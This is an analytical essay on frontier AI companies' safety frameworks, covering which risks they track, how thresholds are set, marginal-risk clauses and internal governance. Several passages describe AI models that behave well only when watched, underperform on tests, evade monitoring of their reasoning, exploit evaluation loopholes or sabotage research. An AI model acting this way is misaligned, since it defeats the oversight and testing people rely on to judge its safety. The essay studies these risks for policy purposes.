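OpenAI has the clearest rules. Under its April 2025 framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A risk must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met them. OpenAI put some other risks, including models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, into "Research Categories" while it works on ways to assess them. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for tracking these risks. That is generous, since OpenAI was still developing the threat models and tests for them. They also criticize OpenAI for not explaining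 why the excluded risks failed its criteria.

Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for setting a threshold, because a company can't act on a test score it can't get. But being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it smaller, and a company that can't tell how close its model is to being dangerous has reason to be more cautious.

Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. Its reason, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear threat models. At least Cohere gives a reason, and it may have described the research fairly, but weak evidence for a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. The checklist gives extra credit to companies that specify what would make them start tracking an excluded risk, which is especially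 important for a company that is waiting for better research.

### Looking for risks nobody has listed

The company that builds a model often has the first chance to notice a new danger. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to search for unknown risks before release, using both their own staff and outsiders. This search is called open-ended red teaming because the testers don't start from a fixed list of dangers. A good framework would explain how much time, access and expertise the testers get. They might find a new kind of risk, or a new way for a familiar one to arise. For example, a model that can read much longer documents may learn a dangerous task from instructions that were too long for its predecessor to use.

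No company scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding such risks.

A lack of methods probably doesn't explain the low scores for identifying new risks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but got no credit because its framework didn't include it. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the 2025 version scored 0%.

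Companies did slightly better on finding new risks after release. Meta scored 63% for planning regular threat-modelling exercises and for being willing to add "entirely new risk domains". But it would update its assessments only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, even though a model could be dangerous well before that.

A company can promise to give a named team a certain number of weeks with each model before release to search for unknown risks, and an outsider could check whether it kept that promise. The company can't promise that the team will find such a risk, and a grader can't easily tell a good search that found nothing from a poor one.

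### Loss of control

Companies can list a risk without having much of a plan for it. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, the lowest for any type of safeguard in the study. Loss of control is harder to guard against than misuse because the model itself might try to get around the safeguards. A filter that stops a beginner from getting help with a pathogen doesn't protect a company from a model that has learned to behave well only when someone is watching.

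OpenAI scored highest, with 30%, mainly for describing what its safeguards should achieve. For example, it might show that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This describes a desired result but not how to achieve it. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety without a plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches". Google DeepMind also declined to set criteria for how much risk it would accept from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it considered its thresholds for this risk exploratory.

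Stelling and colleagues accept that this vagueness may reflect real uncertainty, since nobody knows how to solve the problem. The 6% score therefore partly reflects the state of the science. This uncertainty excuses a company for not having a solution, but not for failing to say what it will do if its models become dangerous before it has one.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI said its 2025 update brought "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A good argument for this focus is that a framework's main tools, which are tests before release, thresholds and halts, work best against sudden, enormous harms traceable to a particular ability. The invented company from earlier can work out how a beginner's questions could lead to a pathogen, and add a filter to stop this. It's much harder to imagine a test score at which a model starts to make people value human work less,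 or a filter that would prevent this. Covering thirty risks may also leave the safety team less time for the few that could kill millions of people.

A company can still test for risks that its framework leaves out. OpenAI, for example, tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, false statements and several other problems that its framework doesn't track.

Experts disagreed about OpenAI's update to its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that several praised its clearer risk categories and its greater emphasis on autonomous replication and on models evading safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, including persuasion. OpenAI had rated its earlier o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, but the new framework didn't track it.

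### Three categories out of 24

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic case against a short list of risks. It compares OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. These range from cyberattacks and weapons to discrimination, inequality, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems.

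Coggins and colleagues then used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes it easier or harder for people to do. In the theory's terms, a keep-out sign discourages entry, while a locked door refuses it. They treated the framework as an object of this kind and asked whether each provision demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. They also asked who each provision applies to, since a rule may bind a safety adviser but not the chief executive.

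One analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests testing for some risks in three of 24 risk categories, and research without systematic testing in another three. It only allows, rather than requests, testing in the other 18. Coverage is incomplete even within the first three categories. For example, the framework requests tests for chemical and biological weapons, but not for autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

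OpenAI's framework covers three of the repository's 24 risk categories, but that count depends heavily on how the repository divides up the risks. It puts cyberattacks and all kinds of weapons in one category, while discrimination and toxicity get three. Adding tests for more weapons would therefore leave OpenAI's count at three, while adding a test for offensive language would raise it to four. The count reflects the framework's narrow scope, which OpenAI intended, but doesn't measure how much catastrophic risk the framework misses.

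Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This is a useful warning against treating a policy as a guarantee. However, any voluntary policy would fail the same test, so the test doesn't help distinguish good frameworks from bad ones.

They also find that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. As evidence, they say OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" levels because it hadn't used them in practice. This inference seems weak, because the previous version already allowed the release of medium-risk models, according to Fortune. Their finding that the chief executive can overrule or bypass the company's safety advisers is much stronger, because the framework explicitly allows it.

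The better argument for covering many risks is that severe harm doesn't have to be sudden, new or easy to measure. Coggins and colleagues cite allegations that AI persuasion has already contributed to several deaths, and they warn that risks can interact. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues also supports broad coverage, since it found a sizeable chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks. Saeri also worked on the affordance study, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Still, if the experts are even roughly right, a framework that tracks three or four risks leaves out many possible catastrophes.

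The two sides are closer than they seem, because a company can consider many risks and set thresholds for only a few. For each of the others, it could explain why a threshold wouldn't help and which other policy deals with the risk. Most of the companies in the study didn't do this.

### Starting from the customer

Cohere and NVIDIA start from the settings where people will use their models. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and rates harms by their likelihood and severity in that setting (Cohere, 2025). It considers discrimination by a tool that summarises job applications both likely and severe. Malware could also do severe harm, but Cohere thinks its customers are unlikely to produce it, because businesses control how their staff use company systems. It acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks as a consumer chatbot.

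NVIDIA keeps a repository of potential hazards, matches them to its assets, and scores each risk by likelihood, severity and observability. Stelling and colleagues call this scoring sophisticated, but say it doesn't seem to connect to risk scenarios. They give NVIDIA 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks. Cohere, which came last overall, has the highest score on that criterion, 75%.

This approach has advantages. A bank that uses a model to search its own documents faces different risks from a public website, and a company that focuses on unlikely catastrophes may neglect everyday harms to its customers. If every developer adopted the same four domains, some would spend effort on tests that matter little for their products.

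But the setting can change. For example, a thief who stole the model wouldn't follow the customer's rules for staff. Cohere also lets customers run its models privately, where Cohere can't see how the models are used and relies on customers to monitor for misuse. Its method also favours familiar harms. Cohere rates discrimination as highly likely because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm", but the amount of research reflects how much attention a harm has received, not how likely it is. Cohere excludes autonomy risks because the research is immature, so a new danger could count as unlikely simply because it is new.

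### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has put manipulation back on its list of risks, but only in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Legal requirements probably had more to do with the change than new evidence did. OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory", which shows that a company can cover a risk before it knows how to test for it. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for an influence campaign that involves many accounts, but monitoring can only find a campaign once it has begun.

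The same document has three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model can reliably evade detection, including when the company monitors its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. These tiers are more concrete than a promise to do research, but they are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, also covers loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't list manipulation.

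Coverage can also shrink. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported that same month that every member firm had a framework that identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum may have written its report before the change, or counted Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

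Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps all four domains and adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches the main thresholds. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to tell when it is being tested. Google also promises to keep assessing whether other risk domains exist, but only as part of its broader research.

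Unlike the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, this version of Google's framework has conditions for accepting misalignment risk. Google must judge either that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The second option is worrying because a model that is good at stealth may also be good at hiding dangerous tendencies.

The new version also treats internal use differently depending on the risk. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model externally, since most would-be attackers are outside the company. For misalignment and automated AI research, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployment", because a misaligned model could sabotage research or weaken security without being released. But it doesn't require these safeguards for further development, so their coverage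 depends on which internal uses Google considers high-risk and when it decides that a model has moved from development to use.

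## How specific should a threshold be?

After listing a risk, a company must decide how much of it is too much. Published thresholds range from "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives compared with what people could do without it, to AI research running at five times its 2024 speed. Schuett, Choi and colleagues write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Even so, a grader can check whether a company's threshold follows from any view about how much risk is acceptable.

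### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

Stelling and colleagues check whether a company states its risk tolerance and derives two thresholds from it, one for its key risk indicator (KRI), such as the 60% test score in the earlier example, and one for its key control indicator (KCI), such as the filter's 99%. They then check whether the company gives evidence that the remaining risk is within the tolerance.

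The invented company can put numbers on this chain. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack with a pathogen, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. That gives 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected successes a year, or one every 50 years. If the model's help raises each attacker's chance to 0.2%, the expected number rises to 0.04 a year, an increase of 0.02.

The company will tolerate its model adding at most 0.001 successful attacks a year, counting an attack as successful if it kills at least 1,000 people. Without safeguards the model would add 0.02 a year, so the safeguards have to prevent 0.019 of that, or 95%.

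The tolerance also determines when the safeguards should start. The model adds 0.001 successes a year once each attacker's chance rises from 0.1% to 0.105%, so the KRI threshold should be set at the test score that corresponds to that increase. If the company waits until the model doubles an attacker's chance, a model just below the threshold can add nearly 20 times the stated tolerance.

Anyone can also run this calculation backwards, from a company's threshold to the risk it accepts. On the same numbers, a company that requires no extra safeguards until its model multiplies an attacker's chance by five is accepting up to 0.08 extra successful attacks a year. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that a company without a stated tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders have trouble scrutinising it.

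### The inputs nobody can measure well

The arithmetic is easy, but every input is a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the tolerance at 0.001.

| Assumption | Successes added per year | Share the safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02 | 95% |
| 5 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 100 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.002 | 50% |
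| Chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.08 | 98.75% |
| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 0.06 | 98.3% |

The safeguards may let through half of the added risk in one row and only 1% of it in another. No one has the data to choose between these rows. Anterola and colleagues point out that there have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts can refine their guesses but can't check them against outcomes.

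The model's effect on an attacker is a little easier to study, because researchers can compare people who have the model with people who don't. But these trials measure the quality of a written plan or laboratory protocol, and someone still has to estimate how much a better plan would change the chance of an attack.

The effect of the safeguards is also uncertain. The filter blocked 99 of 100 attempts, which is above 95%, but with so few attempts its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. A real attacker can also keep trying. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 69 requests has an even chance of getting help at least once. Against attackers who try that many times, the filter removes only about half of the added risk, leaving ten times the tolerance. A better KCI would measure how much time and skill a determined attacker needs to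 get useful help.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Because the inputs are so poor, companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly state how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

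Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, since risk is what people care about, but it's harder to tell reliably whether a model has crossed one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly finds that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society but are currently hard to implement, because reliable risk estimates are difficult to produce.

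This seems like the right way to divide the work. The company makes its rough estimate in advance, when no launch depends on the answer, and afterwards only has to run tests. But this works only if the company publishes the estimate and the reasoning that links it to the capability threshold. Otherwise outsiders see the 60% pass mark without knowing how much risk it represents.

### Scores for the chain

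In Stelling and colleagues' study, companies do worst on risk analysis and evaluation. Even a framework that combined the best existing provisions would score 39% on it, the lowest such score among the study's four dimensions.

All twelve companies score below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta gets 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Some of them describe the harm they want to prevent. Meta scores 75% on the qualitative part of the criterion because it lists catastrophic outcomes in each risk domain, and xAI gets 50% for naming more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of them gives a maximum acceptable probability for such an event, and without one, nobody can judge whether 95% is enough. Almost all the companies also score 0% for seeking outside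 guidance on how much risk to accept, although outsiders would bear most of that risk.

Eight companies score 10% or less on numerical KRI thresholds. None scores above 10% on numerical targets for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which testers can get past a filter. Companies do better at describing their targets in words. For example, OpenAI scores 75% for distinguishing between resisting attempts to get around safeguards, detecting harmful use, and limiting access to trusted users.

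Companies set more specific targets for protecting their models from theft. Google DeepMind scores 50% on numerical security targets because it refers to levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Companies could probably publish better targets for their filters too, since they already test them. Publishing the numbers might embarrass a company or help attackers choose a model, but neither problem prevents the company from setting a target.

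Google DeepMind also has the highest score, 50%, for showing that its pairs of thresholds keep risk within tolerance. Half the companies score 10% or less. This link between thresholds and tolerance would justify all the others, but a company can't really show it until it has stated a tolerance.

### What the thresholds say

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says, much like the UK guidance, that different evaluators should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. "Meaningful uplift" fails this test. In the worked example, one evaluator could call an increase from 0.1% to 0.105% meaningful because it uses up the whole tolerance, while another could dismiss anything short of a doubling.

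The thresholds for automated AI research are easier to compare, because they all concern the speed of progress.

| Framework | How much faster | Faster than what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Five times, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Twice, plausibly because of automation | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
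| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | "Substantially", with twice as an example | 2020–2024 rates |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially" | "Historical rates" |

OpenAI's wording looks the most precise. A model crosses its "Critical" threshold for self-improvement if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also cross the threshold. OpenAI says its framework sets "thresholds we can measure".

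The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* disputes this. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, how to compare progress between releases, or how many months "several" means. The number of months makes a big difference, because at five times the normal speed, three months contain 15 months' worth of progress and six months contain 30. The post also objects that the threshold is too high, since a company could see years of progress before it had to act. More precise wording wouldn't address that objection.

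Google DeepMind's change removed the "2x", which was only ever an example, and the fixed period. Losing the fixed period may matter more, because "historical rates" can come to include the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to detect. If the rate of progress grows by half every year, it will be about five times the original rate after four years, but only one and a half times the previous year's rate.

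The same revision merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without them. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores and found no clear justification for the changes. The company did give a general reason in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), saying that it "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. A definition that leaves out lesser threats can be sharper in that sense but still be harder for an outsider to apply.

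According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy doesn't specify in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed the chemical and biological thresholds. The upper threshold concerns significant help to groups such as teams with expert backing. In the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic accepted that "many models already" give such help if the wording is taken at face value. It argued that this very literal reading doesn't match the risks the policy is about, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but the threshold doesn't constrain the company much if it can decide after testing that the words meant something else.

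### A proposal for shared thresholds

Anterola and colleagues try to replace these wordings with minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. They produce a usable proposal for cyberattacks and for automated AI research, but not for biological weapons.

Their method for cyberattacks is the same as in the worked example, but it measures harm in dollars. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide this between ten kinds of attack and estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To keep the addition below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce the model's exposure to attackers to roughly 1.5% of its level under public access.

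These figures warrant a lot of caution. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and about 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders also use AI, but the model leaves out any benefit to them. They calculate that if defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above the benchmark. The benchmark also doesn't fit well, because the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while $68 billion is the annual total for many mostly small crimes.

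The proposed cyber threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed the whole attack within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. No model from before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two out of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. A shared minimum would have applied to both models, which is a strong argument for having one.

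Anterola and colleagues don't want a decision to depend on one lucky run, so they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they choose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. The opposite error is also likely, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time and stay below the threshold. More runs would make the second error less likely, but to fix the first, the company would need to set a minimum success rate above zero.

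For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. They argue that AI currently helps most with planning and some design work, while obtaining materials, stabilising the pathogen and spreading it remain difficult. They would therefore count only a model's help at those harder stages.

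That restriction is hard to reconcile with their formula. A model that doubles the chance of success at any one stage doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however difficult the other stages are. The overall chance may still be tiny, but in the worked example a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% exceeded the tolerance by a factor of 20. Ignoring the planning stage would make sense only if attackers nearly always succeeded at it already.

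The threshold isn't ready to use because Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole attack, leaves room for models to improve, and has been checked by several groups. They present this as a finding about what researchers need to measure next.

For automated AI research, they propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved at about 44 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, compared with a baseline of 16. That is 2.7 times the baseline, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold.

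The proposal sets its threshold at five times the normal speed of progress because all three companies could accept that figure. It argues that this roughly matches Anthropic's threshold of double speed, which looks stricter. Three months at five times the normal speed gives a company 12 extra months of progress, and so does a year at double speed. But a company could progress at three times the normal speed for years, gaining 24 extra months of progress each year, and cross Anthropic's threshold without ever crossing the shared one. Standards based on what companies already accept usually have this weakness.

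### Would more numbers help?

The main argument for specific thresholds is that outsiders can check them. They could see that Google DeepMind had dropped its "2x" because the earlier version stated that number. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This would have been harder to notice if the draft had referred only to "significant" cyber capabilities.

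A common objection to numerical thresholds is that they give a false sense of precision. In trials that Anterola and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 improved people's scores on biological protocols by a factor of 1.97, just under a threshold of 2. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence interval, so the result can't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. A precise threshold can also be arbitrary. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that Anthropic used a threshold of at least fivefold uplift in a trial of Claude Opus 4, and says it's unclear where such thresholds come from.

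This is a good reason to publish the uncertainty and the reasoning behind a number. It's a weaker reason to prefer vague words, because writing "meaningful" instead of "2x" makes the uncertainty harder to see without reducing it.

Numerical thresholds can also become outdated as models improve. Models now score about 93% on one cyber benchmark that Anterola and colleagues considered, so it can no longer separate dangerous models from very dangerous ones. The forum post on OpenAI's threshold suggests halting when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR. But according to Anterola and colleagues, METR's measure was also close to its limit by May 2026 because it contained too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. A company can replace an outdated test while keeping the same tolerance, but if it hasn't stated a tolerance, nobody can tell whether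 the new test is stricter or looser.

The most serious objection to a specific threshold is that a company will aim to stay just below it. The company could train a model to score slightly lower, or choose when to measure it. Suppose a new model scores 21 points higher than its predecessor on the index that Anterola and colleagues use. If the company releases it after 91 days, the rate of improvement is 5.1 times the baseline, which crosses their threshold. Waiting another week lowers the rate to 4.8 times, which is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that auditors may need to check models before release.

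A model can also affect its own test results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

A company can largely answer these objections by treating scores above and below the threshold differently. If a model scores above it, the stronger safeguards apply automatically. If it scores below, the company still has to argue that the model is safe, using expert judgement and whatever other evidence it has. Training a model to score just below the threshold would then gain the company very little.

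A qualitative threshold can work when a company resolves doubts in favour of caution, as OpenAI has done. It treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability although it lacked definitive evidence that the model did. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The relevant threshold is described in words, but it still led OpenAI to warn the public while it was unsure whether Astra had crossed it. However, a less careful company could use the same wording and resolve its doubts the other way.

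How exact a number needs to be also depends on what it triggers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes some thresholds that lead to further assessment and others that lead a developer to restrict or pause its work. A rough number is fine for the first kind, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. A company has more reason to want good evidence before it stops a project.

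### Marginal-risk clauses

Even a precise threshold offers little protection if it changes with what competitors do. Several frameworks have a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company judge its model by how much risk it adds beyond that already posed by competitors' or other available models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0, and Stelling and colleagues therefore lowered its score for defining a risk tolerance. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had similar capabilities without equivalent protection.

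OpenAI can also reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. The forum post calls this an "escape hatch", but according to its footnote, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a competitor's unfiltered model already gives attackers all the help they can use, a filter on another model may protect nobody while still blocking legitimate questions from biologists. The Frontier Model Forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors keep weaker safeguards. Comparing two models on the same test is also much easier than estimating the absolute risk from either.

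Judging a model by its marginal risk is a problem because every company can argue that its own model adds almost nothing. In the worked example, suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either one without a filter would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the first company releases its model unfiltered, the second adds almost nothing by doing the same. The first company can then point to the second and say that its own model adds almost nothing either. Both claims about marginal risk are true, but together the companies have added 0.02 successful attacks a year, which is 20 times the tolerance.

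If every developer made OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor, this would not happen, because no developer could go below the others. But if one developer makes no such promise, the rest can still reduce their safeguards to just above that developer's level. A developer that makes the promise also has to judge its competitor's safeguards from outside, when it would benefit commercially from finding them weak.

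A fixed baseline avoids much of the problem. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 doesn't change whether OpenAI's model crosses it. The company can still take competitors into account when it decides which safeguards are worth having. A grader should give this arrangement more credit than a threshold that itself depends on competitors, especially if the company must publish both the total risk from comparable models and the risk it believes its own model adds.

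## What makes a framework binding inside the company and in law?

A capability threshold only helps if someone at the company acts when a model crosses it, and that person may be under heavy pressure to launch the model. Stelling and colleagues therefore grade who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them, and who later checks what happened. The law adds some outside pressure, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

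### The three lines

The criteria draw on the three lines model, which banks and many other large companies use to organise risk management. The first line is the people who take risks in their daily work and must manage them. The second line advises those people and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and independently checks whether the rest of the system works.

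Suppose the invented company's model scores 64% on the pathogen test, four points over the threshold, and a product manager wants to release it next week. The company needs a named risk owner, a manager personally responsible for the pathogen risk. Otherwise each team can assume another team is handling the result. The company also needs a risk committee of senior managers, so that the decision doesn't rest with one person whose bonus depends on the launch.

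An executive risk officer leads the second line, so that someone senior has time to follow the risk and has no product to defend. The company also needs a body that can challenge management. Managers who have worked on the model for a year might persuade themselves that 64% is close enough to 60%, and this body should make them defend that view to people who haven't worked on it.

Internal audit deals with failures that management doesn't know about. For example, managers may believe that the filter is running when an engineer switched it off months ago to make the product faster. Board oversight is for cases in which the chief executive is the problem, since the risk officer and the product manager both work for the chief executive. If these checks fail, an employee who knows the filter is off needs a safe way to report it, preferably to someone other than the person who switched it off.

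### Scores for the checks on management

Most of the twelve companies describe how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten score at least 50% for this. Their frameworks contain much less about who could stop a bad decision.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owner | Microsoft 75%, Anthropic and NVIDIA 50% | Nine at 25% or less |
| Management risk committee | G42 90% | Meta 25%, nearly all the rest 0% |
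| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%, eight at 0% |
| Advisory committee | OpenAI 90% | Meta and Naver 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| Challenge to management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, seven at 0% |
| Board risk oversight | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or less |
| Protected reporting | Anthropic and G42 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75%, most of the rest 10% or less |

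The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%. Anthropic scored highest because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about models and oversees how the company implements its policy. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this officer belongs to the first line of defense or the second, which matters because someone who approves a launch can't also be an independent check on it.

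OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gets 90% as an advisory committee. It reviews the evidence, judges how capable a model is and how much risk remains after safeguards, and recommends what to do next. It gets only 50% for challenging management because OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without it. Board oversight gets 90% because the board can reverse decisions and one of its committees can demand reports. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention internal audit, so the board would depend heavily on what management chose to tell it.

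G42's Frontier AI Governance Board also gets 90% as a risk committee. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel, so none of them seems to work mainly in selling products. Naver's 90% for board oversight is a little generous because its board or risk committee makes the final decision itself, so nobody above it reviews that decision.

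Google DeepMind scores 12% on governance overall. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that could be involved in decisions, but version 3.0 refers instead to the "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but an outsider can no longer tell who is responsible.

The seven companies that scored zero for internal audit may still have internal auditors. Amazon and Meta almost certainly have them, as large public companies generally do, but their frameworks give those auditors no role in checking AI risk. Even Microsoft's framework, which mentions "independent internal audit", does not make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed procedures.

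Low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores on thresholds. A company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would score 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Nobody knows how to reliably measure the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic, but banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that improving governance is mainly a matter of adopting existing practices, while risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet.

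### "Will" and "may"

A company can have all of these bodies and still leave the final decision to one or two people. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. This isn't a fault in itself, since someone has to decide. A grader should look at what the decision-makers have to do before they decide and who learns of the decision.

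Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in a Risk Report before two executives approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, then receive the report and the reviewers' comments. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. This extra step makes sense because every developer can make the same argument by pointing to its competitors.

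The wording of a promise can also leave a company discretion, as Stelling and colleagues found when xAI revised its framework. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment. It wrote instead that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, and that it "may notify" law enforcement. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, and its scores fell for outside testing, emergency procedures and information sharing.

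If the invented company writes that it "may delay release if the filter underperforms", nothing it does afterwards can break that promise. A firmer version would say, "If testers get past the filter more than once in 100 attempts, the head of risk will block the release until the filter passes a new test." This specifies a trigger, an action and a responsible person. Graders can't just check whether the company wrote "will" instead of "may", though, because a promise that it "will consider" a delay doesn't commit it to one either.

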